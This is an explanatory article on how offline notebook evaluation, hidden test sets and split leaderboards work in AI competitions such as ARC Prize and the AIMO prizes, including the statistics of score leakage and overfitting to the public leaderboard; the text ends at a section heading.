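# Offline notebook evaluation in AI prize competitions

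## Why some AI competitions run the entrants' code themselves

In offline notebook evaluation, entrants to an artificial-intelligence competition submit a program rather than a set of answers. The organiser, or a platform acting for it, runs the program on a computer with no internet connection and a fixed amount of processing power, and marks its answers to questions the entrant has never seen. The program is submitted as a notebook, a document made up of blocks of code that the computer runs from top to bottom. Two large series of contests work this way. ARC Prize sets abstract visual puzzles and small games, and the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) prizes set competition mathematics. Both use Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests.

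Most Kaggle contests have asked for much less. A copy of Kaggle's documentation, posted by a user on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, describes the standard format. Entrants download all the data, including the test questions, generate predictions on their own machines and upload them in a file for Kaggle to score. For a long time, Kaggle put no other constraint on the method, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*, a handbook for entrants.

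An organiser who receives only a file of predictions cannot tell how the entrant produced them. If one of the answers is 204, the entrant's program may have computed it, or the entrant may have got it from a commercial chatbot, a search engine or a friend with a mathematics degree. This probably mattered little in many of the older contests. In one, entrants had to predict which insurance policy a shopper would buy, and neither a chatbot nor a friend would have known.

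In July 2026 Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, said he had given that year's International Mathematical Olympiad questions to four leading AI models and that all four scored the full 42 points, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). His claim comes from a LinkedIn post, not a controlled test. But if it is even roughly right, anyone with a subscription to such a model could upload near-perfect answers to olympiad problems, and the organiser would be scoring the model rather than the entrant's own work.

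Organisers who do not run the systems themselves have to trust entrants to follow the rules. At the same olympiad, technology firms received the problems after the human contestants had sat the exam, and the firms had to return solutions within a time limit. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their models. Xiaohongshu said that it had strictly prohibited human intervention during testing. There is no particular reason to doubt this, but the company has an interest in its own score.

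### Self-contained entries and outside help

A contest that runs the code can ask for something firmer than an assurance. It can ask for a self-contained entry, meaning an entry that produces its answers during the scored run using only the code, data and model weights submitted with it. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Whoever holds the file of weights, and a large enough computer, can run the model.)

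Entrants could get outside help by calling a stronger model or retrieving answers during the run, by bringing stored answers, or by using stronger models while building the entry.

The simplest way for an entrant's program to get outside help is to call a stronger model. The program forwards each test question to a commercial system through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another, and copies down the reply. The program could also retrieve answers without a model by searching the web, querying a database that the entrant keeps elsewhere, or passing the question to a person who types back an answer. Both kinds of help need a network connection while the program is running, so cutting the connection stops them, whatever the entrant intended.

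Disconnecting the computer from the network doesn't block help that entrants got before the run. An entrant who obtains the test answers in advance can store them in the entry's files, so that the program looks them up instead of working them out. Organisers can guard against this by keeping the questions secret. An entrant can also use a stronger model while building the entry, by having it write the code or invent practice problems, or by training a smaller model on its outputs, which researchers call distillation. By the time the organiser runs the program, this help is already built into its code and weights.

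A program built around a distilled model is self-contained in the intended sense because it works out its answers during the run, using weights included with it, whereas a program that looks up stored answers relies on answers that existed before the run began. The stronger model that the distilled model learned from may deserve much of the credit, but hardly any entrant starts from nothing. ARC Prize (2026) awarded a mid-competition prize for the best entries up to 30 June. Tufa Labs took first place with a program that runs Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the second- and third-placed entrants both used Gemma-4-31B, from Google. These are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and all three entries ran them locally. The entrants did not train these models from scratch, and the definition does not require them to.

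How much an organiser controls depends on which program it runs. Under the *AI Models Track Rules Format* (2026), which covers a contest for AI developers attached to the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), each organisation runs its own model on the problems, and Kaggle scores the resulting solution in a fixed environment. Kaggle therefore controls the scoring but not the step of real interest, in which the model works on the problem. The organisers permit a good deal during that step, but they require each organisation to declare whether the run involved internet access, code execution, or retrieval and search tools. ARC Prize and AIMO forbid internet access, so they don't need to ask about it.

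### The contests and their organisers

In a Kaggle code competition, entrants submit a program and the platform runs it. According to Kaggle's documentation, each contest may allow or forbid internet access, outside data and the installation of extra software, so a code competition is not necessarily offline. The hosts of ARC Prize and the AIMO prizes chose to make theirs offline.

ARC Prize tests whether a program can work out a rule it has not met before. François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the original collection of puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input, with two attempts allowed. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), every puzzle follows a different logic, so that nobody can prepare for a particular one. The 2026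 contest has one track for these static puzzles and another for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar video-game-like environments in which the program has to discover both the goal and how to reach it.

The first contest on these puzzles, in 2020, offered $20,000 and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduces the games. Chollet and Mike Knoop later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which launched a competition in 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. The foundation thanks its sponsors in its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The prizes for 2026 total $2 million. ARC Prize's competition page lists its goals as more researchers exploring new ideas, open-source progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), and an earlier arrival of AGI. ARC Prize also states that entries have no internet access during evaluation, so there can be "no API-based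 systems like GPT/Claude/etc."

ARC Prize's stated aims suggest that the internet restriction is meant to encourage open research rather than to prevent cheating. Chollet and colleagues complain that industry laboratories no longer publish most of their frontier research. They present the prize as a way of paying people to share theirs, which is why winners must release their code. An entrant who calls a commercial model cannot release that model. According to the 2025 rules, the foundation measures commercial systems on a separate leaderboard, which has no internet restriction and no share in the competition's prizes (ARC Prize, 2025).

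The AIMO prizes have a narrower subject, mathematics, and a single named funder, the trading firm XTX Markets. According to the firm's *Updates*, it launched the $10 million fund in November 2023. Half of the money is for a grand prize for the first publicly shared model to perform at IMO gold-medal standard in an approved competition. The rest, up to $5 million, is for progress prizes. The firm's announcement, *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches*, gives the fund's purpose as spurring "the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically".

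The first progress prize, in 2024, used problems at the level of intermediate high-school competitions, below IMO difficulty. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that the field had grown to more than 4,000 teams by the third, in 2026. The grand prize's "publicly shared" requirement serves much the same purpose as ARC Prize's ban on APIs. A program that forwards olympiad problems to a closed commercial system could score very well, but publishing it would give other researchers only the forwarding code. AIMO Prize (2026) went further in June 2026, announcing a contest limited to base models from three families, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, which it calls "fully open". The developers of these models publish training data and code as well as weights, and many open-weight models would not qualify.

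### Hidden questions and two leaderboards

Stored answers are useless to an entrant who does not know the questions. Both series therefore use a hidden test set, whose questions and answers are available only to the platform during scoring. Entrants still want to know how they are doing during a contest that runs for months, so Kaggle splits the test set in two. It shows scores on one part during the competition, on the public leaderboard. It withholds scores on the other part until after the deadline, when they form the private leaderboard, which decides the winners.

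Suppose a mathematics contest has ten hidden questions, five for the public leaderboard and five for the private one. Team A submits eight versions of its program, keeping every change that raises its public score, and climbs from 2 out of 5 to 5. Team B submits twice and ends with a public score of 4. Team A is in first place when the contest closes, but Kaggle then reveals the private scores, and Team B wins with 4 to Team A's 2. Some of Team A's changes had improved its program only on the five questions behind the public leaderboard, perhaps by luck. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and Kaggle warns entrants that it is very easy to do.

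Neither team in the example has read any of the ten questions. The word "public" refers only to the ranking, which anyone can see. In an offline code competition, the questions behind it are typically unpublished. For the second AIMO prize, the organisers wrote 110 problems, published ten as samples, and divided the other hundred between the two leaderboards. The winning team reports in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) that it solved 34 of the 50 problems on the private leaderboard.

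ARC Prize 2025 also used different puzzles for its live and final rankings. The live ranking used what the organisers call the semi-private set, whose unpublished puzzles may have leaked because the organisers also sent them to commercial model providers. The final ranking used puzzles that the organisers had kept to themselves. Each set holds 120 puzzles, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

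A public score can also help determine who wins prize money. According to *The Progress Prize* (2024), XTX Markets reserved most of that year's $1.048 million for the first team to reach 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards. If entrants had been able to read the public half of the questions, the public leaderboard requirement would have been almost worthless.

The older format, in which entrants submit files of predictions, offers no such protection. Entrants have every test question from the first day. The organizers withhold only the answers and the list of which questions count toward each leaderboard.

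### Other reasons to run the code offline

Some organisers say they run code offline to prevent cheating. Štefánik and colleagues, who are planning a follow-up contest about the models entered for the AIMO prizes, list offline execution among their measures against cheating and overfitting, along with hidden tests, submission limits and compliance checks after the deadline. In its own case for code competitions, however, Kaggle cites two other advantages and does not mention cheating. All entrants have the same hardware allowance, and the winning models tend to be far simpler than in other contests because they have to run within the platform's limits.

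Equal hardware prevents entrants from winning by using more computing power. Many programs for ARC puzzles generate candidate solutions and test them against the examples, so they do better the more candidates they can try. Chollet and colleagues conclude that it no longer makes sense to score an approach without specifying its computing budget. They estimate that one method from 2024 could have reached the 85% needed for the grand prize by working through roughly 100 million programs per puzzle, at a cost of several million dollars for a hundred puzzles. This would have cost more than that year's $600,000 grand prize, but without a cap on computing power, a wealthy entrant could still have paid that much to take first place. The organiser can enforce a cap because it owns the machine, and because a program without an internet connection cannot send work to a larger computer elsewhere.

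The test questions need protection too. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*, part of a guide to Kaggle contests, traces code competitions to this concern. Kaggle wanted to stop entrants from scrutinising the test data, so it gave them a few examples and swapped in the real test set only when they submitted. An internet connection would undo much of this protection, because a program could send the questions to its author. Even a legitimate call to a commercial model puts the question on another company's servers. ARC Prize's organisers treat puzzles that have been sent to such servers as at risk of leakage, and describe only the set they have never shared as "theoretically free" of it.

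Sponsors who pay for open research also want a winning program that other people can use afterwards. A program that has just run on someone else's machine, from its own files and within a known budget, already meets much of that requirement. An entry that depended on a commercial model would be less useful because it would stop working or start giving different answers whenever the company withdrew or altered the model, and neither the sponsor nor the entrant could control that.

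## How an offline notebook is run and scored

Kaggle runs each entry twice. The first run uses sample questions, and the entrant can see everything that happens. The second run, which produces the score, uses the hidden test set and shows the entrant almost nothing. According to ARC Prize's instructions for its 2026 contest, the "Save & Run All" button starts the first run and "Submit to Competition" starts the second.

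The Hugging Face user ExampleTestcase posted *gpt-oss-120b-aimo3*, a notebook for the third AIMO prize that shows what the trial run and the scoring run involve. It uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The same code has to work on the author's own computer, in Kaggle's online editor and in both runs, so it repeatedly checks which environment it is running in and adjusts accordingly.

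### Packing the entry

Entrants have internet access while they prepare their entries, but they must attach everything the program will need to run offline. Kaggle presents the attachments to the program as folders. The AIMO notebook reads the model's weights from one folder and some supporting files from another.

Smaller files are easier to forget than the weights. A language model works with numbered fragments of text called tokens, and the software that turns text into tokens needs a table of them. On a connected computer, this software can download the table automatically the first time it runs, and the user may never notice. The AIMO notebook has the software load a previously downloaded copy from a specified folder.

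Software packages must also be available offline. Python programmers normally install packages with a program called pip, which downloads them from a public index on the web. According to the *ARC-AGI-3 Kaggle Gateway Deployment Specification*, a technical account by SciLayer Systems, a group that has entered the contest, the notebook sets pip to ignore the index and install from a folder of package files that comes with the competition's data.

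Very little outside help is blocked at this stage. A commercial model may have written all of the code. Kaggle applies one automatic check, which disables the Submit button if an entrant attaches outside data in a contest that forbids it. The check doesn't help in contests where entrants are expected to bring their own models.

The AIMO notebook contains code for calling a model on another computer. During development, its author could send the questions to a rented machine instead of using Kaggle's graphics processors. A comment next to this code reads "Does not work without Internet or on submission". With the settings in the posted version, the notebook does not use the remote machine when it runs on Kaggle, and sets the machine's address to "NOT_AVAILABLE". The organisers don't need to find such code or work out its purpose, because the scoring run would have failed if the author had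 forgotten to change the setting.

### The trial run

Once the entrant saves the notebook, Kaggle runs it from top to bottom on its own hardware, with the attached files and the organisers' sample questions. The entrant gets back the files the notebook wrote and a log of what it printed. If the notebook crashed, the log normally shows where.

The trial run mostly tests whether the code works at all. The AIMO notebook removes the answers from the organisers' sample problems and passes the questions to its solver, but it attempts only a few that its author considered hard. It recognises these by particular words, such as "tournament", and returns 12315 for all the others. The ARC-AGI-3 notebooks that SciLayer describes play no games during the trial run and only write a result file containing one made-up row.

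To enter the contest, the entrant picks a file from the trial run's output and presses the submit button. This confuses people because it looks like uploading a set of predictions. In *Kaggle Code Competitions*, a discussion on the forum of the fast.ai programming course, one user explained that the chosen file is not a prediction made in advance. Kaggle reruns the whole notebook and scores the file that the new run produces. An entrant would therefore gain nothing by filling the first file with excellent answers, whether by hand or with a chatbot's help.

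Kaggle's rerun repeats everything in the notebook, including any model training. Another user in the same discussion waited about five minutes for a score and thought the repeated training wasteful, especially for larger models. The AIMO notebook avoids this problem because it loads already trained weights and does no training.

The trial run can also test whether the program works offline. ARC Prize tells entrants that internet access is disabled in every Kaggle session that uses a graphics processor or similar accelerator. If an entrant in such a session has forgotten to include the table of tokens, the program fails in the trial run, when the entrant can still read the error message and fix the mistake.

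PreFer, a data challenge on predicting fertility, uses a similar sequence. According to its help page *Frequent errors during submission, and how to debug* (2024), every submission first runs on fake data, and only programs that pass this check run on the real holdout set. The fake data allow entrants to test their code without seeing anybody's real records.

### The scoring run

When the entrant submits the notebook, Kaggle reruns it with the hidden questions in place of the samples. Kaggle also sets a marker that identifies the run. The AIMO notebook and the ARC-AGI-3 notebooks check for this marker and change their behaviour to suit the run. For instance, the placeholder answers are used only in the trial run.

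The AIMO notebook reads the weight files from disk into memory. It then starts vLLM, an open-source program that runs a language model and accepts requests for it, much as a commercial provider's server would. A large model takes time to load, so the notebook checks repeatedly, for up to about 15 minutes, whether it is ready.

The notebook queries the model through OpenAI's own client library, which developers also use to call OpenAI's commercial models over the web. Here, the library sends its requests to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. The notebook supplies the text "sk-local" in place of a paid access key, because the local server accepts any text. A request to OpenAI's web address would have failed because it would have had to leave Kaggle's machine.

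A web search would fail in the same way. The entrant can't intervene either, so if the program misreads the third question, nobody can correct it before the fourth.

The program can still use tools, as long as they are on the machine. The AIMO notebook makes eight attempts at each question in parallel. In each attempt, the model can write Python code, run it and read the result. The notebook then chooses an answer by a vote among the attempts. Tufa Labs' prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 entry also runs code. According to ARC Prize, the entry's model plays the games by writing Python in a live session, as if each game were a programming problem.

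When a connection is blocked, the program sometimes waits for a reply instead of producing a clear error. *Docker Container "Time Limit Exceeded" Error in Validation* (kbnam, 2024) describes a program that finished in under 10 seconds locally but ran for more than 13 minutes on Grand Challenge, a platform for medical-imaging contests, until it hit the time limit. Another user suggested that the program was trying to download a medical image, which the platform doesn't allow. Kbnam had probably overlooked a line of code.

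The scoring run produces a file of answers, which the platform's scorer compares with the correct ones. The entrant receives a score, and even that reveals a little about the hidden questions. If the run fails, the entrant usually receives little more than a short error message.

Platforms keep these messages short because a detailed log could leak the test set. If a program printed every question it received, its author could read them all in the log. AIcrowd, another contest platform, shows entrants the logs from its validation run but generally not those from the test run, and says this is to prevent data leaks. DrivenData, also a contest platform, does the same. When an entrant there, niksss-, asked for help with a failed submission, they were told that error messages appear only in the "smoke test", DrivenData's name for its trial run.

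Honest entrants have to guess what went wrong when the scoring run fails. SciLayer reports that many ARC-AGI-3 entries passed the trial run and then failed with a message that began "A system error. Please try resubmitting". Resubmitting didn't help. SciLayer found that the notebooks typically failed because they tried to play on ARC Prize's public game service, while the scoring run required a separate one that Kaggle provides.

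### All the questions at once, or one at a time

In the ARC-AGI-2 track, the program gets all the puzzles in one file and writes all its answers to another, so it can read every puzzle before answering any. It can do the small ones first, work on several at once and spend any remaining time on those it has not solved. It can change any answer until the run ends.

In the third AIMO prize, the entrant instead writes a function called "predict", which takes the text of one problem and returns a whole number between 0 and 99,999. Kaggle's software runs this function inside a small server. A second program, the gateway, holds the problems and sends them to the server one at a time, waiting for each answer before sending the next. Kaggle uses the same software package in other contests, and there too the gateway goes through the test set and writes the submission file, so the entrant's code only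 has to return answers.

The two runs differ by a couple of lines at the end of the AIMO notebook. In the trial run, the notebook starts its own gateway and passes it the file of sample problems. In the scoring run, the notebook starts only the server and waits for Kaggle's gateway to call it.

Serving questions one at a time prevents the program from looking ahead or going back. Suppose the fifth and fortieth problems both depend on the same fact about prime numbers, and the program gets the fact wrong the first time and right the second. If it had all the questions in a file, it could return to the fifth problem and correct its answer, but with a gateway it can't, because it has already submitted that answer.

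The program also has to divide its time without knowing which problems are coming. The AIMO notebook was set up for 50 problems and allowed at most 12 and a half minutes for each except the last. A program that could see all 50 might spend three minutes on the easy ones and half an hour on the hardest. The problems arrive in random order, so the result depends partly on luck. A notebook that gets several long problems early may have to rush through later ones it could otherwise have solved.

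Serving questions one at a time mainly makes the test more like ordinary use, in which a person expects an answer before asking the next question. It adds little protection against outside help, because the closed network connection already stops the program from passing questions to anyone, whether it has one or all 50. Stored answers would work just as well as if the questions were served all at once. The program can also remember earlier questions and use what it learned from them on later ones.

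### Playing games through a gateway

ARC-AGI-3 cannot use a file of questions because its tasks are games, in which each screen depends on what the player has just done. The game therefore has to run while the entrant's program plays it.

The hidden games run in a separate process from the entrant's program, called an agent, which can reach them only by sending requests. If the games ran inside the agent's own process, the agent might read their rules from the code, or try out a move and then undo it. The agent receives the current state of the game, chooses an action, sends it and receives the new state. In ARC Prize's starter kit, entrants normally edit a single file, which has one function for choosing the next action and another for deciding when to stop.

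ARC Prize's *Listen And Serve* documents the server that provides the games and says Kaggle uses it to run entries. Entrants can run the same server on their own computers to practise under similar conditions. The entrant's program calls the gateway, which is the reverse of the AIMO contest.

The server also enforces the rules of play. According to ARC Prize's *Competition Mode*, an agent can open each game only once. It may restart a level, but a request to restart the whole game only restarts the current level. This prevents an agent from playing a game repeatedly and keeping its best attempt. Every available game counts towards the score, including any the agent never opens, so skipping the hard ones does not help. The agent also can't look up its score during play, so it can't try an action and check whether the score went up.

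According to SciLayer, during the scoring run the notebook first checks that it can reach the gateway, then copies ARC Prize's agent software into its working folder, adds the entrant's agent and starts it. The gateway records the agent's actions and writes the real result file, which replaces the made-up row from the trial run.

SciLayer is a contestant, not an organiser, but ARC Prize's documentation supports most of its account. ARC Prize confirms the two runs and Kaggle's gateway, and gives the same result file name and default port, 8001 (a port number tells a computer which program a request is for). The claim that the gateway writes the final file comes from SciLayer, which based its description on ARC Prize's starter kit. ARC Prize tells entrants only that the kit handles the file format and runs the games. SciLayer also cites two entries that completed the scoring run after it adopted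 this method, though they scored only 0.03 and 0.00.

In SciLayer's account, the notebooks set ARC Prize's software to "online" mode even though they run without internet access. In this mode, the software sends its requests over a network, and the notebook gives it the gateway's address instead of the address of ARC Prize's public game service on the web. This works because the gateway accepts the same kinds of request as the public service. The agent's network connection is to the gateway, which is consistent with the ban on internet access in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

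An agent can include a language model if the model runs on Kaggle's machine. ARC Prize's *GPT OSS on Kaggle* offers a template that uses gpt-oss-120b, the same model as in the AIMO notebook. The template includes a warning that the model is slow on the available hardware and that entrants should not rely on it for every decision. The agent cannot call a commercial provider's model, which might well respond faster.

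### Containers at DrivenData

DrivenData has run contests on a similar principle since November 2019, and Gibboni (2021) explains how they work in *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions*. Entrants train a model on their own computers and upload a zip file containing the model and the code that runs it. DrivenData supplies the rest of the software as a container, a package that holds a program's whole working environment, including the exact versions of the libraries it uses.

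The container is public, so entrants can download it and test their code on a few sample items in the same software environment that DrivenData will use. On Kaggle, an entrant who needs an unusual package typically attaches it to the notebook, whereas at DrivenData the entrant proposes adding it to the shared container. Once an automatic test confirms that the container still works and DrivenData accepts the change, every entrant has the package.

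For each submission, DrivenData starts an isolated unit of computing (a "pod") that runs only that program. The pod has no network access and can read the test data but not change them. The program writes its predictions to storage. After the pod shuts down, the platform collects the predictions and compares them with the correct answers. Because the scoring happens outside the pod, the entrant's program cannot interfere with it.

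Gibboni explains that without these precautions, a dishonest entrant's program could email the test labels to its author, or overwrite them to improve its score. He adds that in TissueNet, a contest on diagnosing cervical biopsies, there were so few test images that a determined entrant could have cheated by labelling them all by hand. DrivenData expected to catch anyone who did this when it reviewed the winning code, but it preferred to prevent it by never releasing the images.

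A code execution contest also saves work after the deadline, because the staff have already run the winners' programs. In DrivenData's older contests, the staff had to get each winner's program running on their own machines, which usually took several days of correspondence and often longer.

Kaggle and DrivenData limit outside help in much the same way. Both remove the network connection during the scoring run, and both let entrants prepare their files however they like. Kaggle leaves more of the software around the model to entrants than DrivenData does, which gives them more chances to make mistakes.

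### What the run takes on trust

When a notebook runs offline, no one has to trust entrants about what their programs did during scoring, but the entrants and the sponsor have to trust the platform.

Entrants rely first on Kaggle to isolate the notebooks, and they cannot check whether it really blocked a rival's connection. At least in ARC-AGI-3, the block is also more complicated than cutting off all network access, because the agent must be able to reach the gateway and nothing else. Whoever configures the network has to get that right for every entry.

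Keeping the test questions secret also depends on the staff. Some people at the platform or the organiser must be able to open the test files, if only to put them in place, and the offline rule does not restrict them. Staff could also expose the questions by an honest mistake. On AIcrowd, organisers can show entrants the logs from the test run by changing one setting. There may be good reasons to do this when the questions are not secret, but when they are, it would let them leak through the logs, which the platform had prevented.

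Offline scores are reliable only if the test files are secret and sound. Running a notebook offline doesn't stop it from using stored answers, and the files can give answers away even if nobody leaks them. In an early Kaggle contest on predicting links in a social network, the script that prepared the data mistakenly used "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". As a result, some of the links that entrants had to predict were certain to be real, and anyone who spotted the pattern could identify them. One team did, and finished second. Running its program offline would not have changed the result, because the clue was in the data the organisers supplied.

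## Hidden test sets and what scores reveal about them

The score has to leave the platform's machine after a scoring run, because entrants need it to improve their programs and the organiser needs it to pick a winner. Each score gives entrants a little information about the hidden test set. This score leakage can happen without any intent to cheat. For example, an entrant who tries ten versions of a program and keeps the one with the highest score has used the hidden test set to choose between them.

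### How much one score can reveal

If a test has 50 questions, each marked right or wrong, the score has 51 possible values, from 0 to 50. It can therefore carry at most log2(51) bits of information, or about 5.7, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In general, one submission to a test of N such questions reveals at most log2(N + 1) bits. For 100 questions, the limit is about 6.7 bits.

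An entrant would need far more than that to reconstruct the answers. If the answers in the third AIMO prize are spread evenly from 0 to 99,999, specifying one takes about 16.6 bits and specifying all fifty takes about 830. Even at the full 5.7 bits per submission, an entrant would need at least 147 submissions to learn them all. The answer to an ARC puzzle is a grid of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Writing out the largest grid cell by cell takes nearly 3,000 bits, although patterns in real answers would shorten the description.

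In practice, a score leaks far less information than the limit. It carries 5.7 bits only if all 51 possible scores were equally likely beforehand, and entrants usually have a fair idea of what to expect. If a program tends to get about 25 questions right, a 3 or a 48 is very unlikely, and the score carries less than 4 bits. Some of that information reflects luck, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The same notebook can get 23 on one run and 27 on the next with the same questions.

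The score also shows only the total number of correct answers. If it rises from 25 to 26, the program may have gained one correct answer, or gained four and lost three, and the entrant has not read any of the questions. Most submissions are small variations on earlier ones, so much of the information in their scores is already known.

Some entrants may try to get closer to the limit by designing submissions to extract information rather than solve problems. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) warns that entrants may try to work out the answers behind the public leaderboard and use them as extra training data, or may inflate their public scores to discourage rivals from making a final submission. The limit on each score still applies to them, so organisers can restrain them by restricting how many scores they see.

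### ARC's hundred private puzzles

The original ARC collection, ARC-AGI-1, has 400 public puzzles for training and 400 harder ones that researchers can use to test their programs on their own computers. Its private set has 100 puzzles, and in mid-2024 the organisers added a semi-private set of 100 more.

A program that scores much higher on public puzzles than on hidden ones may depend too heavily on familiar material. On a second leaderboard in 2024, which allowed internet access, the organisers counted a gap of more than 10 percentage points as overfitting. One entry there scored 62.8% on the public evaluation puzzles and 47.5% on the semi-private ones, according to Chollet and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from a difference in difficulty, because the public puzzles have generally been easier.

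The private set had a different problem, which was that the organisers reused the same 100 puzzles in the first Kaggle contest in 2020, in two contests called ARCathons in 2022 and 2023, and in ARC Prize 2024. Each time, entrants saw their scores on these puzzles while the contest was running. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the four contests disclosed 10,000 scores. This is a rough figure. The organisers' report on the 2024 contest counts 17,789 entries in that year alone, though some presumably crashed and received no score.

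They argue that many tiny leaks add up. Suppose an entrant adds a routine for handling mirror images and the score rises from 30 to 32. The entrant can guess that a couple of the hidden puzzles involve mirror images, and will keep the routine. After thousands of such decisions, the programs may suit those 100 puzzles well without being any better at puzzles in general. Teams can also inherit one another's tuning, since entrants in the 2024 contest published hundreds of notebooks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC figure when it describes repeated score reports as a "slow information leak".

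Chollet and colleagues infer this risk from the number of scores and did not measure any tuning. To measure it, they would need to run the same entries on equally difficult puzzles that had never been used to give feedback.

Their published scores allow a rough version of that test, because the semi-private set was new in 2024. The ARChitects, who won that year, got 53.5% on the private set and 56% on the semi-private set. Icecuber, who won the 2020 contest, got 20% and 17%. An entry heavily tuned to the private puzzles should do clearly better on them, and neither of these did. Each difference is three puzzles or fewer, which could easily be chance. Two entries are too few to rule out such tuning, and the two sets may differ in difficulty, but the scores show no sign of a large effect. The ARChitects' later score of 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2 does not help answer the question, because the organisers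 designed the new puzzles to be much harder.

### The best of a hundred runs

An entrant can get a misleading score without learning anything about the questions. Suppose a program has a 50% chance of solving each of 50 questions, with results that vary randomly from run to run. On average it gets 25 right. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically stray from the average, is √(50 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.5 questions.

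Now suppose the entrant submits this program 100 times and keeps the best score. The highest of 100 such scores is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 9 questions, so the public leaderboard will show about 34 for a program whose true level is 25. An entrant who had made a small, useless change before each submission would probably attribute the 34 to the change made just before it.

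A separate private leaderboard removes this bias. The platform scores the chosen entry on 50 questions that were not used to choose it, so good luck on the public questions does not carry over. The entry's expected private score is 25. It may well get 22 or 28, but it is no more likely to score above 25 than below.

The organiser then picks the winner by private score, which also selects the best of many. If 200 teams each entered this same program, the highest private score would be, on average, nearly 10 questions above 25. Any one team's private score is unbiased when considered alone, but the winner's score tends to overstate how good its program is.

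Kosuke Nakago, a Sakana AI employee who competed for the third AIMO prize, thinks luck of this kind decided the contest. *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* (Nakago, 2026) reports that the ranking changed a great deal in the final results, and that scores from the best-scoring shared notebook varied widely. A program that uses its time in a riskier way, for instance by guessing quickly on the hardest problems, has a lower average score than a cautious one but a wider spread. In his illustration, 200 people submit such a program and four of them reach 45 out of 50, which leaves almost no chance for a steadier program with a higher average. This is one competitor's analysis, but the reasoning is sound. When only the top few scores win money, entrants have a reason to prefer a program that occasionally scores very high, even if its average is lower.

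The 50% example exaggerates the noise for strong programs. Suppose a program always solves 40 of the 50 questions and has a 50% chance on each of the other 10. It averages 45, and its best score in 100 runs will be, on average, slightly less than 4 questions higher. That can still matter a lot near the top of the leaderboard. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives 46 as the top score in the third AIMO prize and 42 for the entry it describes, a difference of 4 questions.

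Choosing by public score can also lead an entrant to pass over their best program. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one entrant's submission record from a Kaggle contest. The submission with the highest private score, 0.860, had a public score of 0.844, while others had public scores between 0.852 and 0.856. The one with a public score of 0.856 scored 0.832 on the private leaderboard. Entrants in the same contest discussed a setting that raised the public score but lowered the private one.

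Average scores alone cannot show why scores fall across a whole contest. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that the average private score in the planning track was 11.3 points below the average public score. In the execution track, the difference was 1.4 points. Entrants may have tuned their planning programs to the public questions, or the private planning questions may have been harder.

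### Separate puzzles for feedback and prizes

In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues proposed larger test sets, one for scores during the contest and another for the final result. The organisers adopted this design in 2025. Each submission had to attempt all 240 semi-private and private puzzles in one run, but entrants saw only the semi-private score. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, the organisers would report private scores once, after the contest closed, and only to teams that had released their code.

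Entrants could still tune their programs to the semi-private puzzles, but this would help them on the private ones only if it made the programs better in general. Chollet and colleagues wrote that the design "eliminates" the risk of overfitting to the private set. This is true of score leakage during a single contest. If organisers reuse the private puzzles the next year, the previous year's final scores will have revealed something about them, though much less than 10,000 scores would.

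The two sets must also be about equally hard, or the live score will be a poor guide to the final one. The organisers tested candidate puzzles on more than 400 people and divided the puzzles so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. They also looked for pairs of puzzles that a single program could probably solve, and reviewed them to remove the overlap.

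The winning team, NVARC, was made up of NVIDIA researchers. It scored 27.64% on the public leaderboard, according to NVIDIA, and 24.03% on the private set. The drop of 3.6 percentage points is about four puzzles out of 120. At this level, a score on 120 puzzles has a standard deviation of about 4 points from chance alone, so the drop is no evidence that the team had tuned its program to the semi-private set.

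### Fewer scores and coarser scores

Organisers can also limit the number of submissions, typically by setting a daily maximum. This only moderately reduces the effect of luck on scores. In the example of the program with a 50% chance on each question, cutting submissions from 100 to 10 reduces the expected advantage from about 9 questions to between 5 and 6. A daily limit can also still allow a high total. ARC Prize 2025 ran for more than seven months, long enough for over 200 submissions at one a day. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 entries, a much lower average of about ten per team.

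Submission limits do more against deliberate probing than against picking the best of many submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) compares the two cases for k submissions and a public leaderboard based on n questions. If an entrant fixes all the submissions in advance and takes the best, the error in the best score grows very slowly, roughly with √(log k / n). If the entrant designs submissions to exploit the feedback, the error can grow with √(k / n), so four times as many submissions can double it.

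Rounding the scores may not stop an attack. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle typically rounded to five decimal places, but they prove that an attack can still succeed with rounding steps as large as 1/√n, where n is the number of test questions. With 50 questions, those steps are about 14 percentage points, or seven questions. A leaderboard this coarse would have only about eight possible scores, and honest entrants could make real progress for weeks without seeing it. The AssetOpsBench planning track had a similar problem. Its 20 teams produced just eight different public scores above zero, and four teams tied for first place.

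ARC Prize announced in 2025 that it had made further changes to score reporting to reduce data mining and overfitting, but did not describe them on its competition page.

### The Ladder

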